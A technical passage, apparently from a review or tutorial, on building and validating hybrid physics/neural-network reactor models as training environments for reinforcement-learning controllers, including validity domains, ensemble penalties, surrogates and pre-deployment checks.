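$$Q=g(T)\;UA\;(T_{\text{steam}}-T)$$

Suppose the true $UA$ is 2 kilowatts per kelvin and the formula needs no correction, so $g$ should be 1. With the vessel at 70 °C and the steam at 110 °C, the heat input is 80 kilowatts. Halving $UA$ to 1 and doubling $g$ to 2 also gives 80 kilowatts. The two versions agree at every other temperature too, so they cannot be told apart from any data, and the fitted $UA$ depends on where the optimiser starts.

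A policy trained on either version would learn the same thing, but the fitted constant can mislead anyone who uses it by itself. An engineer who sees a fitted $UA$ of 1 may conclude that deposits have halved the heat transfer. If the engineer then measures the true value and enters it without changing $g$, the simulated steam will supply twice as much heat as the real steam.

The ambiguity is more dangerous when the network's output is added:

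$$Q=UA\,(T_{\text{steam}}-T)+g(T)$$

If the steam stayed at 110 °C throughout the logs, the network could learn the entire heat input, $g(T)=2\,(110-T)$, leave $UA$ at zero, and still fit the data perfectly. But when a policy raises the steam to 120 °C, the real heat input goes from 80 to 100 kilowatts while the model's stays at 80. As with the thermostat records, the logs don't determine the control response, even though the model includes the right formula.

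*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) warns that adding a network can make a constant unidentifiable even if the data would have determined it in the physical model alone. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) describes itself as the first theoretical study of identifiability in hybrid models that learn to generate data. Its proposed remedy is meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks.

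The simplest remedy is to measure a constant and hold it at that value. *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics* (2019) fits a hybrid model of a slider-crank, a mechanism that converts between rotation and back-and-forth motion. The researchers fitted only some of the model's seven physical constants, because a network can otherwise take over their role. Fitting in stages, with the constants first, also helps. *Universal Differential Equations Applied to Bioprocesses* (Menard, 2022) notes that the network's weights then usually start near zero. In the multiplicative steam model, requiring $g$ to average 1 over the data also removes the ambiguity, without changing any prediction.

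An engineer with only a rough value $UA_0$ can use it as a prior, which is a penalty for moving away from an expected value:

$$L=\text{misfit}+\frac{(UA-UA_0)^2}{s^2}+\lambda\sum_i\big(g(T_i)-1\big)^2$$

A small $s$ means high confidence in $UA_0$. The last term is regularisation, which keeps the network's correction small. For an added correction, the target is 0 instead of 1. The weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully. According to *Hybrid Neural Network Augmented Physics-based Models for Nonlinear Filtering* (2022), which uses a similar penalty on the network's weights, too large a value removes the network's contribution and too small a value can let the network dominate the physics model.

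*Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) penalizes only the part of the network's output that the physical model of the medical imaging machine could have produced. In the steam example with the added correction, this penalty would move the whole trend $2\,(110-T)$ out of the network and into $UA$. This gives the correct $UA$ only if nothing else in the vessel depends on temperature in the same way. Heat loss to the room does, so $UA$ would absorb some of it. Varying the steam temperature in the plant would separate the two effects.

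The sharpness-aware method instead looks for a fit whose error changes little when the parameters move slightly. In tests on several physical systems, this helped to some extent to recover the constants. The same paper notes that the correct constants don't necessarily give a hybrid its best predictions on new data, so a good test score doesn't confirm that the constants are right.

### Slow solvers and missing measurements

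Fitting a network through the solver means simulating every batch again after each change to the weights. Menard timed this on 200 simulated runs of a bioreactor. One pass through the data took 14 seconds with a four-layer tanh network, 61 seconds with an eight-layer tanh network, and 110 seconds with a four-layer network of leaky rectified linear units. Menard suggests that the leaky units may be slower because their response has a kink, whereas tanh is smooth. This is plausible because many solvers shorten their steps where a rate changes abruptly.

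Stiffness also slows fitting. A model is stiff when it combines very fast and very slow processes. The fast ones can force the solver to take tiny steps long after they have died away. A half-trained network can make the model stiff even when the plant is not. In the constructed reactor, the explicit Euler method is stable for steps of up to $2/(D+k)$, or 4 minutes with the true $k$ of 0.4 per minute. If the network temporarily returns a $k$ of 40, the limit drops to 3 seconds. Implicit solvers allow longer steps but must solve equations at each one.

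More processors can't speed up the integration of a single run, because each step depends on the one before. Schweidtmann and colleagues add that the fit can get stuck in a poor solution, so engineers normally repeat it from several random starts.

Simultaneous fitting avoids the repeated simulation. The optimiser treats the states at every time step as unknowns and chooses them together with the weights. In a simple version with measurements $y_k$:

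$$\min_{x,\,w}\;\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=x_k+h\,f(x_{k+1},u_{k+1};w)$$

The states only have to satisfy the model's equations at the end of the search, so bad weights early on don't make a simulation diverge. *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025) uses a more accurate version that represents each state with polynomials, so the measurements need not fall on the time steps. However, solving the full problem directly was often computationally intractable. *Training Neural ODEs Using Fully Discretized Simultaneous Optimization* (2025) reports fast convergence on the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system with only two states.

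In the penicillin simulations described earlier, neither simultaneous fitting nor sequential fitting, which estimates the rates first, was consistently better. Sequential fitting let Bradley and Boukouvala use standard software to compare many network designs. Simultaneous fitting could in principle guarantee the best fit if a solver searched all the possibilities, but they say its computing demands limit most applications to small networks.

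Some states aren't measured during a batch. Sobhani, Toliati and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid predictive modeling approach for catalyzed polymerization reactors*, used data from 44 experiments from a Belgian resin company. An infrared probe measured the two main ingredients every minute, but it couldn't distinguish the desired polymer from by-products with the same chemical bond. A laboratory analysis measured the products only once, at the end. The team estimated the reaction rate at each minute from the ingredients, trained a network on those estimates, and used linear regression to divide the output between the polymer and the by-products. They report a maximum error of 3.5% for the products. However, they had no direct measurements to check the model's product concentrations during the batch, and a policy that adjusts the feed partway through would depend on those concentrations.

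### Noise in a simulated bioreactor

Menard's bioreactor also shows how measurement noise affects a hybrid model. The simulated plant followed a variant of the Haldane model, in which cells grow more slowly when there is too much nutrient or product. Menard's hybrid kept the balances for cells, nutrient and product but used a network to calculate the growth, consumption and production rates. For comparison, a partial model used the same balances with constant rates.

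The training data had noise of 1%, 5% or 10% of the signal's standard deviation. The hybrid still tended to predict better than the partial model, but its predictions oscillated more as the noise increased. Menard thinks training probably pushed the network to match the noisy readings exactly. The partial model had only two constants to fit, and the noise changed them by less than 5%. It was too simple to predict well, and Menard acknowledges that it may have been too constrained for a fair comparison.

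As with an unstable solver, a policy could learn to counteract these false oscillations. Stopping the fit early or penalising large weights would probably reduce them. The hybrid was also less accurate for the product than for the cells and nutrient. In the simulated plant, product formation is always proportional to nutrient consumption, but the hybrid had a separate network output for each. A single output for both would have enforced this ratio and left the network less freedom to fit noise.

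### Simulation speed

A surrogate can predict the next state with one network call. A hybrid's solver may take 125 small steps to cover the same interval and call its network four times in each. If a call takes 0.1 milliseconds, those 500 calls take 50 milliseconds. A surrogate with a larger network might need 0.5 milliseconds for its single call. The effect on training depends on how many steps the policy needs:

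| Training | Hybrid, 50 ms per step | Surrogate, 0.5 ms per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 steps, as in PC-Gym | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10 million steps | 5.8 days | 1.4 hours |
| 150 policies, 10 million steps each | 2.4 years | 8.7 days |

These figures are constructed and assume one processor. Separate simulated runs can use separate processors, so 32 copies of the hybrid could cut 5.8 days to a little over 4 hours. But the slower model still leaves time for fewer of the repeats that a reliable comparison needs. Sobhani and colleagues say that combining complex differential equations with networks makes simulation slow enough to restrict the use of such models for optimisation.

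One solution is to fit a fast surrogate to the hybrid's simulations. Sharma and Liu describe how the software company Aspen Technology uses similar reduced-order models. These are fitted to runs of a first-principles simulator and can extend a model from single units to a whole plant. The engineer can run the hybrid with any control actions, so the surrogate's training data needn't reflect the operators' habits.

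The surrogate doesn't inherit the hybrid's guarantees, however. Its training examples obey the balances, but its own predictions may not, and a policy can exploit the difference. The engineer can build some of the structure back in. In the constructed reactor, the total amount of A and B after a step of length $h$ doesn't depend on the reaction rate:

$$M=2+(C_A+C_B-2)\,e^{-Dh}$$

If the fast network predicts only the fraction $p$ of the total $M$ that is A, and $p$ is limited to between 0 and 1, then $C_A=pM$ and $C_B=(1-p)M$. The two amounts add up to exactly $M$, and neither can be negative. The network could still predict that B turns back into A, which the original hybrid might rule out.

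The policy can also finish its training in the slower model. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, tried this on a simulated call centre. Training directly in the simulator took 116 seconds. Training first in a surrogate took 10 seconds, and the policy then needed fewer than five simulator runs. They report that training was about four times faster, including the 27 seconds spent fitting the surrogate, but the speedup appears closer to threefold from the times they list. Fitting the surrogate also required data from 200 simulator runs, which would have taken longer than training directly. These runs came from training an earlier policy, so the method suits retraining better than a first attempt. When they changed the reward and retrained, using the surrogate cut the total time from 208 to 90 seconds.

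With the constructed figures, training a policy for 9.5 million steps in the fast surrogate and the last 500,000 in the hybrid would take about 8 hours. The final stage can correct behavior that exploits differences between the surrogate and the hybrid, but not behavior that exploits differences between the hybrid and the plant.

### Keeping the model up to date

Plants change after engineers fit the model. Catalysts lose activity, deposits build up on heat exchangers, and suppliers change the feed. Foss and colleagues found that companies maintained models only where they thought it worth the money. Plant staff generally lacked the training to maintain them, and engineers often rewrote a model from scratch because their predecessors had left too little documentation.

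A serial hybrid can make some updates easy. Suppose the catalyst in the constructed reactor loses a quarter of its activity, so the true $k$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3 per minute. The concentration of A rises from 0.4 to 0.5 moles per litre. At that concentration the old network predicts a rate of 0.20 moles per litre per minute, but the mass balance gives $0.1\times(2-0.5)=0.15$. Multiplying the network's output by 0.75 corrects the model, and in principle one steady reading is enough to find that factor. A surrogate has no single number to adjust, so it would need new data at many settings. The hybrid needs no update for a richer feed, but it may need one for a feed with a new impurity, which may change the reaction itself.

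An engineer has to be able to tell from the measurements which part has changed. In a reactor that gives off heat, the tank cools as the catalyst ages and warms as deposits build up on the cooling coil. If both happen together, the temperature may hardly change. An engineer who also measures the concentration of A can separate the two effects using the mass and energy balances. But if the fit has not separated $UA$ from a network's correction, a change in $UA$ is hard to interpret.

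Larger changes require refitting the network. Refitting it to all the records takes longer each year and mixes data from the old plant with data from the new one. Refitting it only to last month's records can make it less accurate in conditions that didn't occur that month. Lawrence and colleagues say that parallel hybrids can make a complex mechanistic model much easier to maintain, because the network learns the mismatch between that model and the plant. Control engineers often take this approach, leaving the equations alone and updating a small correction. Schweidtmann and colleagues found no systematic research on hybrids for plants that change over time, and they say nobody has established which parts to update when there is little new data.

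The policy may need retraining too, as in the Syracuse office after heat lamps replaced the students. A policy trained with catalyst activity as an input can adapt to an ageing catalyst without retraining, as long as the activity stays within the range covered in training. For other changes, the training times in the table apply again after each update.

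## Keeping the policy where the learned part can be trusted

Even if the plant never changes, a policy can exploit a predicted reaction rate that is physically possible but wrong. The balances don't rule out such errors, so the engineer has to limit how far training can depend on the learned component outside the data it was fitted to.

### Validity domains

The validity domain of a learned component is the region of inputs where there is enough data to trust its predictions. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, use it as an extra constraint to keep an optimiser close to the training data and reduce the prediction error at its solution.

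For the cooled reactor, the engineer records every pair $z=(C_A,T)$ that the network received during fitting and draws a region around them. While the policy trains, the environment computes the distance $d(z)$ from the current pair to this region, which is zero inside it, and reduces the reward $R$:

$$R'=R-\lambda\,d(z)$$

If $\lambda$ is too small, the false reward outweighs the penalty. For example, if each kelvin above the logged range raises the predicted reward by 0.05 and the penalty by only 0.03, training will still push the tank hotter.

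The environment can instead end the run as soon as $z$ leaves the region. As with a breached operating limit, the final penalty must be large enough that stopping early never gives a higher return than continuing. If the reward never falls below $-1$ per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the worst possible return is $-1/(1-0.99)=-100$, so a final reward of $-100$ is enough. The drawback is that the policy gets no practice at returning when a disturbance pushes the plant out of the region.

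A data-driven surrogate needs the same check on all its inputs, which is much harder. Suppose 1,000 logged points are spread evenly across the range of every input, and a box is drawn around a new state with sides a tenth of each range. The box contains about 10 points with the hybrid network's two inputs, but only 0.001 on average with the surrogate's six. Almost every new state then has no logged points nearby, so a domain loose enough to let the policy move at all may exclude very little.

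The smaller check works only if the rest of the hybrid is right. The flow is not an input to the network, so a policy can change it freely as long as the concentration and temperature stay in range. If the model omits a reaction that turns the product into waste, slowing the flow, which the check allows, can mislead the policy. A second, looser limit on the flows and feeds is a sensible precaution.

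The shape of the region matters too. The simplest is a box between the lowest and highest logged values of each input. The box includes the hot, A-rich corner that steady logs leave empty, where a runaway could start. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, cuts off most of that corner. A pair $z$ lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded pairs $z_i$:

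$$z=\sum_i\alpha_i z_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

Linear programming can quickly check whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training data, but the hull also includes gaps in that data. If the plant ran only near 322 kelvin in summer and 334 kelvin in winter, the hull includes 328 kelvin. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis*, note that staying inside the hull is necessary but not sufficient. They use one-class classification, which learns a boundary around a single group of examples and can exclude the gaps.

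*Hybrid Modeling of Bioreactor Systems Using First Principles and Deep Neural Networks* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proposed using a convex hull and a confidence interval to define the valid domain of a hybrid bioreactor model when optimising the feed rate. *Construction of a Valid Domain for a Hybrid Model...* (2020), cited in *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model*, combines such a domain with controlled exploration. Some exploration is useful because a fixed domain also excludes conditions where the model would be accurate.

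### Fading the network out

In *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023) let the controller leave the domain but reduce the network's influence outside it. Their column separates a solvent and water from a waste stream whose flow and composition keep changing. The physical model has 108 differential and 27 algebraic equations, and a parallel network corrects its predictions of two compositions. The domain covers only the network's inputs, such as recent errors and flows. The researchers compress these inputs into a few combinations that account for at least 95% of the variance in the training data.

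A one-class classifier gives each point a score $f$, which is zero on the boundary and negative outside. The weight on the network's correction $e$ then depends on the score:

$$\tilde y=y_{\text{phys}}+g\,e,\qquad G(f)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[L\,(2f/m-1)\big]},\qquad L=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $m$ is the negative score at which the weight has fallen to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the weight $G$ is 0.95 on the boundary, 0.5 halfway to $m$ and 0.05 at $m$. To avoid abrupt control moves, the researchers smooth it over time:

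$$g_k=\zeta\,G(f_k)+(1-\zeta)\,g_{k-1}$$

This scheme was designed for model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead with the model and replans at every step. A policy in training could exploit the smoothing. If $\zeta$ is 0.2 and the policy jumps far outside the domain, the network still has a third of its influence five steps later. The environment also has to include $g$ in the state, because the next prediction depends on it.

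Compressing the inputs can also hide departures from the logged data. If two temperatures always rose and fell together in the logs, the compressed inputs may leave out the difference between them. A policy that drives the two apart may then appear to be inside the domain. The engineer can guard against this by also measuring how much of each new input the compression discards.

Fading out the learned part does not discourage the policy from leaving the region where that part can be trusted. It replaces the hybrid's prediction with the physical model's, which may be even more optimistic. A serial hybrid has nothing to fall back on unless the engineer supplies a textbook rate, so a penalty is usually the better choice for this kind of model.

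Elsheikh and colleagues also describe how to enlarge the domain during operation. After the plant has spent a set number of steps where the network had little weight, the program compares the network's predictions with the measured errors of the physical model. If the network did better than assuming that the last error would persist, the program adds the new points to the domain. This test is easy to pass during a transient, when a constant error is a poor guess, so a cautious engineer might also require the network's predictions to be as accurate as they were inside the old domain.

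### Ensemble penalties

A validity domain measures how close an input is to the data. An ensemble measures how much the data leave undecided. The engineer fits several networks to the same logs, from different random starts and perhaps on different selections of batches, and puts each into the same balances. Where data are plentiful, the networks should learn similar rates. Elsewhere they are free to differ. The policy then trains on:

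$$R'=R-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s'_m-\bar s'\big\|^2}$$

Here $\hat s'_m$ is the next state that member $m$ predicts, and $\bar s'$ is the average of these predictions over all $M$ members. *MOPO*, which learns from a fixed dataset, uses a penalised reward of this general form.

The return-gap formula explains why this can work. Suppose the predicted next state is never worth more in the plant than the true next state by more than $c\,u$, for some constant $c$. Substituting this into the formula gives:

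$$J_{\text{plant}}(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R_t-\gamma c\,u_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda$ equal to $\gamma c$, the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the return in the plant. Training raises that bound, and model errors cannot inflate it. This assumes that the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error. Disagreement between networks doesn't guarantee that, because the networks can agree and still all be wrong.

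In the constructed reactor, suppose three networks return rate constants of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.9 per minute at the hot setting, where the true value is 0.4. Their hybrids predict 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 moles of B per litre, which average 1.77 with a standard deviation of 0.12. A cooler setting makes 1.6 in both model and plant, and this time the extra heat for the hot setting costs the equivalent of 0.1 moles of B per litre. After that cost, the hot setting has an average predicted value of 1.67, so the policy chooses it, although its value in the plant is only 1.5. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the predicted value to 1.54, and the policy correctly chooses the cooler setting, but subtracting half a standard deviation lowers it only to 1.604, and the policy still chooses the hot one.

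The right $\lambda$ is obvious here only because the true rate is known. In practice, the engineer can compare disagreement with actual error on regimes left out of the fit, then choose $\lambda$ so that the penalty is about as large as the effect of those errors on the return. If $\lambda$ is too large, the policy stays so close to the operators' habits that there is little reason to train it.

The balances also hide some of the disagreement. The three rate constants differ almost fivefold, but the predictions of B differ by less than a fifth because the material balance caps them all at 2. Measuring disagreement in B is reasonable if the reward depends only on B. If a runaway is a concern, disagreement in the reaction rate is a better measure, because the rate determines how quickly the tank heats up.

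Networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Those with the same architecture may extrapolate in the same way, for example by all levelling off just above the highest logged temperature, so it helps to mix different types. A shared error in the equations is harder to deal with. In the version of the reactor with the omitted side reaction, where the plant measures only B, every member learns the same wrong rate constant and predicts the same false benefit from slowing the feed, so the disagreement, and therefore the penalty, is close to zero.

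### Varying the physics

Varying the equations as well as the networks partly addresses this problem. At the start of each training run, the environment randomly draws values for uncertain constants, such as the heat of reaction and $UA$, from ranges the engineer considers plausible. It may also choose at random whether the reaction scheme includes a waste reaction. A policy that depends on one value or scheme will then do badly in many runs.

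Each variant of the model needs its own network, fitted to the plant logs. If the environment doubles $UA$ but keeps a network fitted with the old value, the combined model no longer matches the logs, and the policy trains on behavior that the real plant does not have. When the network is refitted for each variant, all the variants match the logs and differ only where the logs don't determine the plant's behavior.

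Drawing alternatives at random does not settle how to weigh them. The following table shows how much B, in moles per litre, two schemes predict for the constructed reactor. Both match the measured output at the usual residence time of 10 minutes:

| Residence time | Without waste reaction | With waste reaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 10 minutes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
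| 40 minutes | 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The scheme with the waste reaction is correct. A policy that maximises the average still slows the feed to 40 minutes, because the gain predicted under the incorrect scheme outweighs the loss under the correct one. A policy that maximises the worse of the two outcomes stays at 10 minutes, which is safe but misses the real optimum at 5 minutes.

A policy that observes B and remembers recent readings could do better than both. Slowing the feed slightly from 10 minutes raises B under one scheme and lowers it under the other, so the policy can use this change to tell which scheme applies. It has a reason to learn this test only if it trains on both schemes.

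Random draws can also miss a rare but dangerous combination of constants. Wang, Wilhelm and Stuber (2022), in *Semi-Infinite Optimization with Hybrid Models*, search for the worst case directly. If $h(p)$ is the amount by which the process exceeds a limit when the uncertain parameters are $p$, the question is whether:

$$\max_{p\in P}\,h(p)\le 0$$

Their method uses global optimisation to get within a chosen tolerance of the true answer in a finite number of iterations. They applied it to a wastewater reactor that removes ammonia by nitrification and to a three-phase separator. For the separator, they added a validity constraint because the search kept entering regions where the model's equations failed numerically.

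Such a proof is stronger than any number of random trials, but it applies only to the hybrid model, over the parameter range and reaction schemes that the engineer specified. It does not cover a reaction that nobody thought of.

### Refitting where the policy goes

The most direct remedy for missing data is to collect it. The engineer trains a policy, runs it, adds the new measurements to the records, refits the model and trains again. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Plotzki and Peitz, 2026) compares this repeated refitting with fitting a model once. It uses data-driven surrogates and a simulated fluid, so it is only indirect evidence about hybrid models.

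The fluid lies between a hot plate and a cold one, and rises and sinks in rotating cells. A policy adjusts 12 heaters along the bottom to calm it. The Nusselt number measures how much heat crosses the fluid compared with conduction alone, so 1 means no convection and lower is better. One surrogate learned from 3,300 runs with random heater settings. The other learned from runs of a policy that was itself training in the surrogate, with the two updated in turn. The researchers tested every policy on 20 runs of the full simulation:

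| Where the policy trained | Nusselt number | Policy training time |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to random actions | 3.31 | 6 minutes |
| Surrogate refitted along the policy's path | 2.97 | 17 minutes |
| Random-action surrogate, then full simulation | 2.73 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Refitted surrogate, then full simulation | 2.75 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Full simulation only | 2.74 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
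| No control | 4.00 | – |

The policy trained in the surrogate fitted to random-action data stopped improving after 200,000 steps. Refitting the surrogate closed about 60% of the gap between that policy and the one trained on the full simulation.

Every policy learned to reduce convection by merging the four initial cells into two larger ones. Random heating hardly ever does this, so the random-action surrogate had almost no examples of two cells and could not predict them, which caused the stall. The refitted surrogate could predict them, but it was less accurate for the four cells at the start of each run, where it exaggerated the chaos when the heaters were neutral. Its policy therefore learned more slowly at first and took the lead only after about 350,000 steps.

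The times in the table don't include collecting the data. At 400 steps each, 3,300 runs come to 1.32 million steps, over three times as many as training on the full simulation took, unless many of those runs were the shifted and mirrored copies that the researchers also used. The study also gives only one result per method, with no spread between training seeds, so the small differences among the last three policies mean little. The stall at 3.31 is large enough to take seriously, especially since the missing two-cell states explain it.

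A hybrid's learned rate also needs data from the conditions that the policy creates. But the balances already hold there, and some new plant states give the network familiar inputs, so a hybrid may need fewer rounds of refitting. Refitting could also make a hybrid less accurate at the starting states, and the obvious precaution is to keep the old records in every refit.

Refitting cannot add a missing reaction to the model, but it may reveal that one is missing. If the misled policy slows the real reactor to a residence time of 40 minutes, the measured 0.38 moles of B implies a rate constant of 0.006 per minute, compared with 0.067 before. An elevenfold drop at the same temperature suggests that the reaction scheme is wrong. A flexible network might fit this change with little error, so the engineer should plot the fitted rates as well as the errors after each round.

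The choice of runs also affects what a model can learn. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli, 2025) compares ways of collecting 100,000 samples from simulated control problems. Some methods sampled the whole state space, while others recorded runs of a random policy, a trained policy, or a policy rewarded for visiting as many different states as possible. For two simulated running robots, surrogates fitted to recorded runs had average $R^2$ values of 0.61 and 0.55. Sampling the whole space gave $-4.9$ and $-19.9$, far worse than predicting the mean, perhaps because many of the sampled states are hard for a robot to reach. On the cart and pole, which has only four state variables, sampling the whole space gave a higher $R^2$ than recorded runs, 0.96 against 0.73.

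Data from a mixture of all three kinds of policy gave the best scores across the test sets. The trained policy alone was a poor source of data on the cart and pole because it hardly moved the cart, much as a good operator keeps a plant steady. These scores measure prediction, not control, but they suggest that refitting the model only on the latest policy's runs would be a mistake. A reactor cannot safely run a policy that seeks out new states, so variety in the data has to come from small planned tests and older records.

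In a real plant, every round means running a policy trained on a flawed model. Batch processes suit this because the engineer can review the results and refit the model between batches. Teixeira, Clemente and colleagues (2006) proposed a batch-to-batch method of optimising bioprocesses with hybrid models in *Bioprocess Iterative Batch‐to‐Batch Optimization Based on Hybrid Parametric/Nonparametric Models*. A validity domain fits well into such a scheme because the engineer can widen it a little before each batch and keep the wider limits only if the predictions remain accurate.

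### Checks before deployment

The engineer audits the balances first because this takes minutes. The engineer runs the finished policy in the model and adds up the material and heat at every step. In a serial hybrid, any imbalance beyond rounding error points to a programming mistake, such as code that resets negative concentrations to zero. The plant's records need the same audit. If the measured A and B add up to less than the feed supplied, the model lacks a reaction or an outlet, which the engineer should find before going on.

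The next check is whether the model responds to control inputs in the right direction and by the right amount at the states the policy visits, some of which a small step test may not reach. The same simulated runs show how often the policy leaves the validity domain and which input is out of range when it does. If the policy spends a tenth of its time just above the highest logged temperature, that region is the place to look for a model error that increases its reward.

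Replaying whole regimes held out of the fit then tests the model against real measurements, but only under the operators' actions. To test it under the policy's actions without risking the plant, the engineer needs a second simulator. Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025) show in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how to do this when the second simulator is too slow for training. Their policies set emissions for several countries in a surrogate of a climate model. They sampled 1,000 of the emission paths the policies produced during training, ran them through the original model and compared the resulting temperatures with the surrogate's.

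They also compared rankings, using Kendall's $\tau$. With $n_c$ pairs of paths that both models rank the same way and $n_d$ pairs that they rank in opposite ways, it is:

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n_c+n_d}$$

This is close to the definition of exploitability given at the start, in which a model reverses the order of two policies. The best surrogate had a $\tau$ of 0.996 or higher, so it reversed at most about 0.2% of pairs. Its temperature error was about the same on the replayed paths as on ordinary test data. Another surrogate's error tripled on the replayed paths in one of the two scenarios, from 0.0007 to 0.0021 kelvin. The ordinary test had not shown this increase.

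The good result owes much to the range of data used to fit the surrogates. The researchers fitted them to changes in emissions growth of up to 7.5% a year, and the policies could change it by at most 5%, so no policy could go outside the range of the data. Where it is safe, an engineer can do the same by testing the plant over a slightly wider range than the policy may use. However, the researchers did not vary the climate model's physical constants, so the replay tested agreement with only one version of the physics.

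A high $\tau$ can also make a model look better than it is. Paths from early in training may differ so much that any reasonable model ranks them correctly, but choosing a final policy depends on small differences among the last few. $\tau$ is therefore worth computing separately for the late paths, with the full reward.

For a reactor, the second simulator should be built by different people or on different assumptions. If it uses the same reaction scheme as the hybrid, the replay will repeat any mistake in that scheme and the two simulators will agree. The engineer should also let the policy control the second simulator directly, because a fixed schedule of coolant temperatures can send an unstable reactor off course where the policy would have corrected it. The difference between the policy's returns in the two simulators estimates the return gap. If the gap is large, comparing the reaction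 rate and heat flow at the point where the runs diverge can show which term to investigate.
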